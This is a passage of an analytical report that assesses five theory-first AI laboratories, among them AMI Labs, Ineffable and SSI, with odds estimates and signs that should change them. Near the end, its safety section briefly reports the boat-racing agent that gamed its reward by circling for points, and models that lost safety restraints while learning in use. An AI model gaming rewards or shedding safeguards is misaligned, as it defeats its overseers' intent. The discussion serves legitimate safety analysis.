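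Automated research is a good reason to trust the old base rate less and to widen the range around 2 percent. It is a weaker reason to raise the estimate for a particular venture, because the laboratories that scale language models have the same tools, more computers and results that are easier to measure.

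## Current ventures and what the record implies for them

Since 2024 investors have funded many new AI laboratories, often called neolabs, and many of their founders came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, cites a count of 29 neolabs that had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent of the neolabs studied had anything to sell. Some neolabs work on ordinary language models, but the founders of the five below think larger language models won't be enough, and each has a different account of what is missing.

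### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to develop JEPA, his method of predicting an abstract summary of a video instead of its pixels. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion.

LeCun explains the theory in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) by comparing it to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules. He thinks leaving out unpredictable details is fundamental to intelligence. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

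The main technical danger is "collapse", in which the network gives every input the same summary. If it summarises every video as the number 7, it can predict the next summary perfectly without having learned anything. Builders therefore have to force the summaries of different inputs apart. In late 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed doing this by spreading the summaries evenly in all directions, and proved under simplifying assumptions that this spread best prepares the network for unknown later tasks.

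The second half of the theory is planning. A world model $P$ takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, so $s_t = P(s_{t-1}, a_t)$. To reach a goal $g$ in $T$ steps, the system looks for the actions that bring the last predicted state closest to it:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \lVert s_T - g \rVert$$

Suppose a robot has to push a cup from 20 cm to 50 cm from the edge of a table. Its model predicts that a gentle push moves the cup 10 cm and a hard push 25 cm. Two gentle pushes would leave the cup at 40 cm, two hard ones at 70 cm, and one of each at 55 cm, which is closest to the target, so the robot plans one of each. It makes the gentle push first and then checks where the cup is. If the cup slid 15 cm instead of 10, the robot makes a new plan from 35 cm.

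Meta's V-JEPA 2 robot works in this way. Meta's researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of trials. Longer tasks are much harder because errors accumulate. A plan of 50 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of going as predicted, succeeds about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels drop more detail and look further ahead, but he says researchers still need to build it.

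Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but found that current models remain brittle. AMI has given no date for a general system. A vice-president told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

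### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led AlphaZero, left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised Europe's largest seed round, $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Silver's theory is that superintelligence will come from reinforcement learning alone, in agents that learn from their own experience without imitating human data.

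AlphaZero is the best evidence for this. It learned chess from the rules and 44 million games against itself, and beat the strongest conventional program. But a computer can play a chess game in seconds, and the rules determine who won. If each game had been a one-hour task in the physical world, a single robot would have needed about 5,000 years. Ineffable therefore needs either accurate simulations or a way to learn from far fewer attempts. It also needs a reward for tasks that have no simple score.

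The past work of Silver's new colleagues gives mixed support to the central claim. Three of the six worked with him on AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar started by imitating human games, and DeepMind found that versions trained without human games were far weaker. More encouragingly, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and others reported in *Nature* in 2025 that an automated search had discovered a learning rule that beat human-designed ones on Atari games. Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable. The company has no product and has announced no intermediate target.

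Sutton, who taught Silver, is making a similar bet. He left John Carmack's company Keen in July to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises Sutton's view that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Part of Oak's approach already has experimental support. In 2024 Sutton and colleagues showed that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn from new data, and that resetting a few little-used units at a time preserves it.

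### Ndea

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, founded Ndea in January 2025 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. They did not disclose its funding at the time. In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that definition, a model that solves a puzzle after training on a million similar ones has shown skill but little intelligence.

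Ndea proposes to search for a short program that fits a given set of examples, which is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 15.6 billion programs of six steps (50⁶). If a neural network can narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 15,625 remain. The system would also save useful pieces of programs so it could solve later problems in fewer steps.

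Chollet said in 2025 that Ndea's first milestone would be to solve ARC-AGI with a system that started out knowing nothing about it. That is a good milestone because outsiders can check it, although Chollet designed the test himself, as Numenta designed its own benchmark. The leading language models already do well on ARC-AGI-2, so Ndea would have to beat them on efficiency.

The theory is also hard to refute. When OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the first ARC-AGI in December 2024, Chollet called it a breakthrough and suggested it was probably searching for programs written in ordinary language. If a language model's success is also evidence for program search, only a direct comparison can show whether Ndea's version adds anything. Google DeepMind has shown that program search is useful. Its AlphaEvolve system, announced in 2025, used language models to propose programs, kept the ones that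 scored best, and found a way to multiply certain matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever and Daniel Levy run Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which was founded in 2024 and says it has one goal and one product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that it has raised $7 billion and employs over 50 people. Nvidia invested in July 2026 after what NVIDIA (2026) calls "rare access" to the research. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*.

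Outsiders know the theory mostly from interviews. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) describes his view that another hundredfold increase in scale would help but would not transform AI. On the curve OpenAI published with GPT-3, a hundred times the compute cuts prediction error by about 20 percent, so the disagreement is over how much a cut of that size matters. Sutskever thinks current models generalise much worse than people do. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview reported by The Decoder, that he wants a system like "a superintelligent 15-year-old". It would know fairly little on release and then learn any profession by doing it. He expected such systems to take 5 to 20 years to develop.

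Rumours have circulated in the absence of news from SSI. On August 26, Globes reported that SSI investor Gavin Baker expected the company's first language model by early the following week. It also reported that experts believed the model could update its own connections while reading. Two months later, Rojas wrote that SSI had still released no research or product.

### Unreasonable Labs

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, raised $13.5 million for Unreasonable Labs in March 2026, about one eightieth of what Ineffable received. Cao thinks people invent ideas by continually revising a graph of concepts, while a trained language model can only recombine what its fixed connections already contain. The company attaches a symbolic procedure to a language model and markets the combined system as a way to generate scientific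 hypotheses.

Its best-known demonstration was a design for a strong, flexible, light sheet, layered like the scales of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design, though they acknowledged that they were not trained to judge it. The literature on such structures also goes back decades, so the demonstration cannot show that the symbolic part did anything new.

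Cao's claim about language models also looks weaker than it did in March. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. But the proof also gives some support to neurosymbolic AI, because it was written in Lean, a formal language whose rules let a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Neural networks and explicit rules work well together, but it is much less clear that a small company needs to design a new kind of mind to combine them. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, describes a London laboratory launched in October by Thore Graepel, a co-creator of AlphaGo. One of the laboratory's co-founders complains that the arguments models produce "basically can't be trusted",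 but a proof checker already solves that problem wherever people can state the question formally.

### Do they belong with the old programs?

The three-question test gives these answers:

| Venture | Did theory fix the design first? | Would the founders keep it after poor results? | Do they aim at general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Partly | Probably | Yes |
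| Ndea | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yes | Unknown | Not directly |

The second column relies on what the founders have said and done before. LeCun worked for more than ten years on learning from video. He gave up predicting frames but kept the goal, so he may be more flexible about methods than his reputation suggests. Sutskever has already moved from championing scale to looking for something else. The entry for Ineffable is "partly" because reinforcement learning is a general method that improves with compute, and the company's main theoretical commitment is to avoid human data.

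Cyc is a poor guide to companies that train neural networks on the newest chips. Ineffable, for instance, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors through Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. But these companies still belong in the reference class, because Numenta's and Vicarious's systems also learned from data and fell short. Funding is a bigger difference. No earlier theory-first company had a billion dollars before its first product, so these ventures can at least test their designs at a scale where the results are informative.

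Some firms with similar slogans are not taking a theory-first approach. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, also builds world models, but it does so by applying empirical scaling to images and three-dimensional scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer whose performance improves with training compute.

Within the range of 1 to 8 percent for general success, we put AMI and Ineffable around 4 percent, because both use general learning methods that have produced good results. We put Ndea nearer 2 percent, and Unreasonable Labs below 1 percent because it has little money and a narrower aim. These estimates are judgements that someone else could reasonably double or halve, and they cover only success by the theory's own route. Any company with several billion dollars can now also try to train an ordinary language model, since the general method is well known. If SSI released a capable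 one with a few additions, the company would have succeeded, but outsiders would still need to find out whether its secret theory had contributed.

### The old causes of failure

| Venture | Hard step left for later | Outside test | Pressure from general methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Planning over long periods | Tests of physical prediction and robot control | Large laboratories also build world models |
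| Ineffable Intelligence | Rewards and realistic practice outside games | None announced | Language models already use reinforcement learning |
| Ndea | Learning reusable pieces of programs | ARC-AGI | Language models do well on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | None announced | Unknown |
| Unreasonable Labs | Inventing concepts that a language model lacks | None beyond its own demonstration | Claude produced a similar design |

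Every venture with a public plan has left a hard step for later, but the perceptron's supporters did the same, so an investor should not worry much about that column. The second column deserves more weight. AMI and Ndea look best there because other people can measure physical prediction and count solved puzzles. Ineffable could easily match them by choosing a task outside games and publishing its scores.

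SSI is the most worrying case by this standard. Secrecy protects it from competitors, but the people best placed to notice if its theory is wrong all work for the company or own part of it. Nvidia's investment suggests that at least one well-informed outsider liked the research, but it isn't independent evidence, because Nvidia also sells the processors that SSI will buy.

### What researchers expected, and what happened

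Many researchers shared the founders' doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people in 2025, and 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Most respondents were academics, who rarely train the largest models but also have less money at stake in the answer.

That majority looks less persuasive at the end of 2026. The leading models still do not meet Epoch's standard for an employee, so the respondents may yet be right under a strict definition of AGI. But the methods that led to the Riemann proof were mostly in use when they answered. The proof is also better evidence than company praise, because anyone can check it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president calling GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", but OpenAI has an interest in promoting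 its own product.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, took a middle position. He told a podcast that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and gave a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" were still missing. This is more encouraging to the neolabs than the survey, because it suggests that what is missing could be found. But each neolab's chance is still small. If there is a 50 percent chance that an idea is missing, and a 10 percent chance that one of the theory-first ventures would then find it first, all these ventures together have a 5 percent chance of supplying it.

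### The founders' best case

People learn from very little experience. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to apply for a licence, which is perhaps 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. Something in the human brain must account for the difference, and whoever finds it would have a large advantage in robotics and other fields where data is expensive to collect.

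LeCun answers the objection that a teenager has already spent 16 years looking at the world by saying that this is his point. At the RAISE conference in July, he said that small children understand the world better from looking at it than any chatbot does from reading (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He usually calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives some 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model.

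The comparison is somewhat misleading. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a moment earlier, so the useful information is a small fraction of the total. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason. Still, video contains a great deal that text leaves out, and a method that could use it well would be valuable.

OpenAI is also a good precedent for the founders, because it beat the much larger Google to a popular product based on the transformer, which Google had invented. Large firms can miss the value of their own inventions, particularly when their existing business is doing well.

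#### Can large laboratories simply copy what works?

Large laboratories are less likely to be surprised by a new approach now, because they are already exploring alternatives. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large generative world models, Microsoft is building models that generate video game environments, and OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer to study new architectures. An idea that improves results at a small scale would probably spread through these companies within months, by publication, hiring or purchase. They could then use it to train models with far more computing power than the inventor has.

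General language models have already surpassed one neurosymbolic result. In 2024 DeepMind combined neural networks with formal provers to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard while working in ordinary English.

Being acquired can still be good for investors. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it would join the chip company AMD, with Li as AMD's chief scientist. A theory-first company bought like this would be classed as "contributed part" if its methods ended up in capable systems. Narrow success is also realistic for firms that pick a limited market. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) reports that Accelerated Understanding, a Californian company, has replaced the transformer with a type of network designed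 for physics and plans to sell it to chip designers and energy companies.

### What follows for safety programs

SSI is the only safety program with funding on this scale that intends to build superintelligence itself. If it produces a capable system, it will probably be because it found a method that scales, which wouldn't show that the system is safe. A model that keeps learning after release is harder to check because tests of the first version may not apply a year later. Experts quoted by Globes say that earlier attempts to train models while in use sometimes made them lose their safety restraints.

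New designs could also make existing safety work less useful. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from their training text. An agent like Ineffable's, which learns only from rewards, would not have that starting point. OpenAI saw a harmless example in its early years, when an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points because this scored more than finishing the race.

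LeCun thinks planning with a world model would be safer, because the builders can reject any plan the model predicts will break a fixed rule. Like the gatekeeper in Safeguarded AI, this protection depends on the accuracy of the world model.

For programs that leave building the AI to others, contributing a part is the more realistic hope. This requires a tool that works on models other people train, costs little to use and is ready in time. Safeguarded AI's verification software could meet those conditions. The non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, has a similar plan. It wants to define safety goals precisely and invent mechanisms whose guarantees still hold when people combine the mechanisms into larger systems. Cryptography is a good precedent for turning vague ideas into usable mathematics. But cryptographers can state exactly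 what an attacker should be unable to do, and nobody has managed to write an equally exact requirement for a general-purpose AI.

Scientist AI falls between the two kinds of program. LawZero could fail to build a highly capable system and still contribute a guardrail that others use. We would expect neither a highly capable system nor a useful guardrail from a safety program that needs its own new architecture, has little computing power and offers no result that outsiders can test before the system is finished.

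### Signs that should change the odds

An observation should move a forecast according to how much more often it would occur in ventures that succeed than in ventures that fail. Suppose a company starts with a 2 percent chance of success, or odds of 2 to 98. If a result is five times as likely in a future success as in a future failure, the odds rise to 10 to 98, a chance of about 9 percent. A new funding round might be only 1.2 times as likely, because many failures raise money too, so it would lift the chance to 2.4 percent.

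| Observation | Effect on the venture's odds of general success |
|---|---|
| Its design beats a well-tuned transformer with equal data and compute, and the lead holds or grows at several sizes | Much higher |
| Outsiders repeat the result, and removing the theory's special ingredient makes it disappear | Higher |
| One system handles several kinds of task that its builders did not prepare it for | Higher |
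| The company publishes a dated target on a public test and meets it | Higher |
| A famous researcher joins, or investors raise the valuation | Almost unchanged |
| The company misses a target and then redefines it | Lower |
| General models match its best demonstration within a few months | Lower |
| A large laboratory adopts the method | Lower for the venture, but "contributed part" becomes much more likely |
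| The company switches to training an ordinary language model | Possibly higher for the company, but lower for its theory |

For AMI, the most informative result would be a robot that plans a multi-step task in an unfamiliar building, compared with a video-predicting model given the same training. Ineffable could show an agent that learns useful work outside games without human examples and needs less practice with each new kind of task. Ndea has already named its test. For SSI, almost any published measurement would be informative, because it has published none so far.
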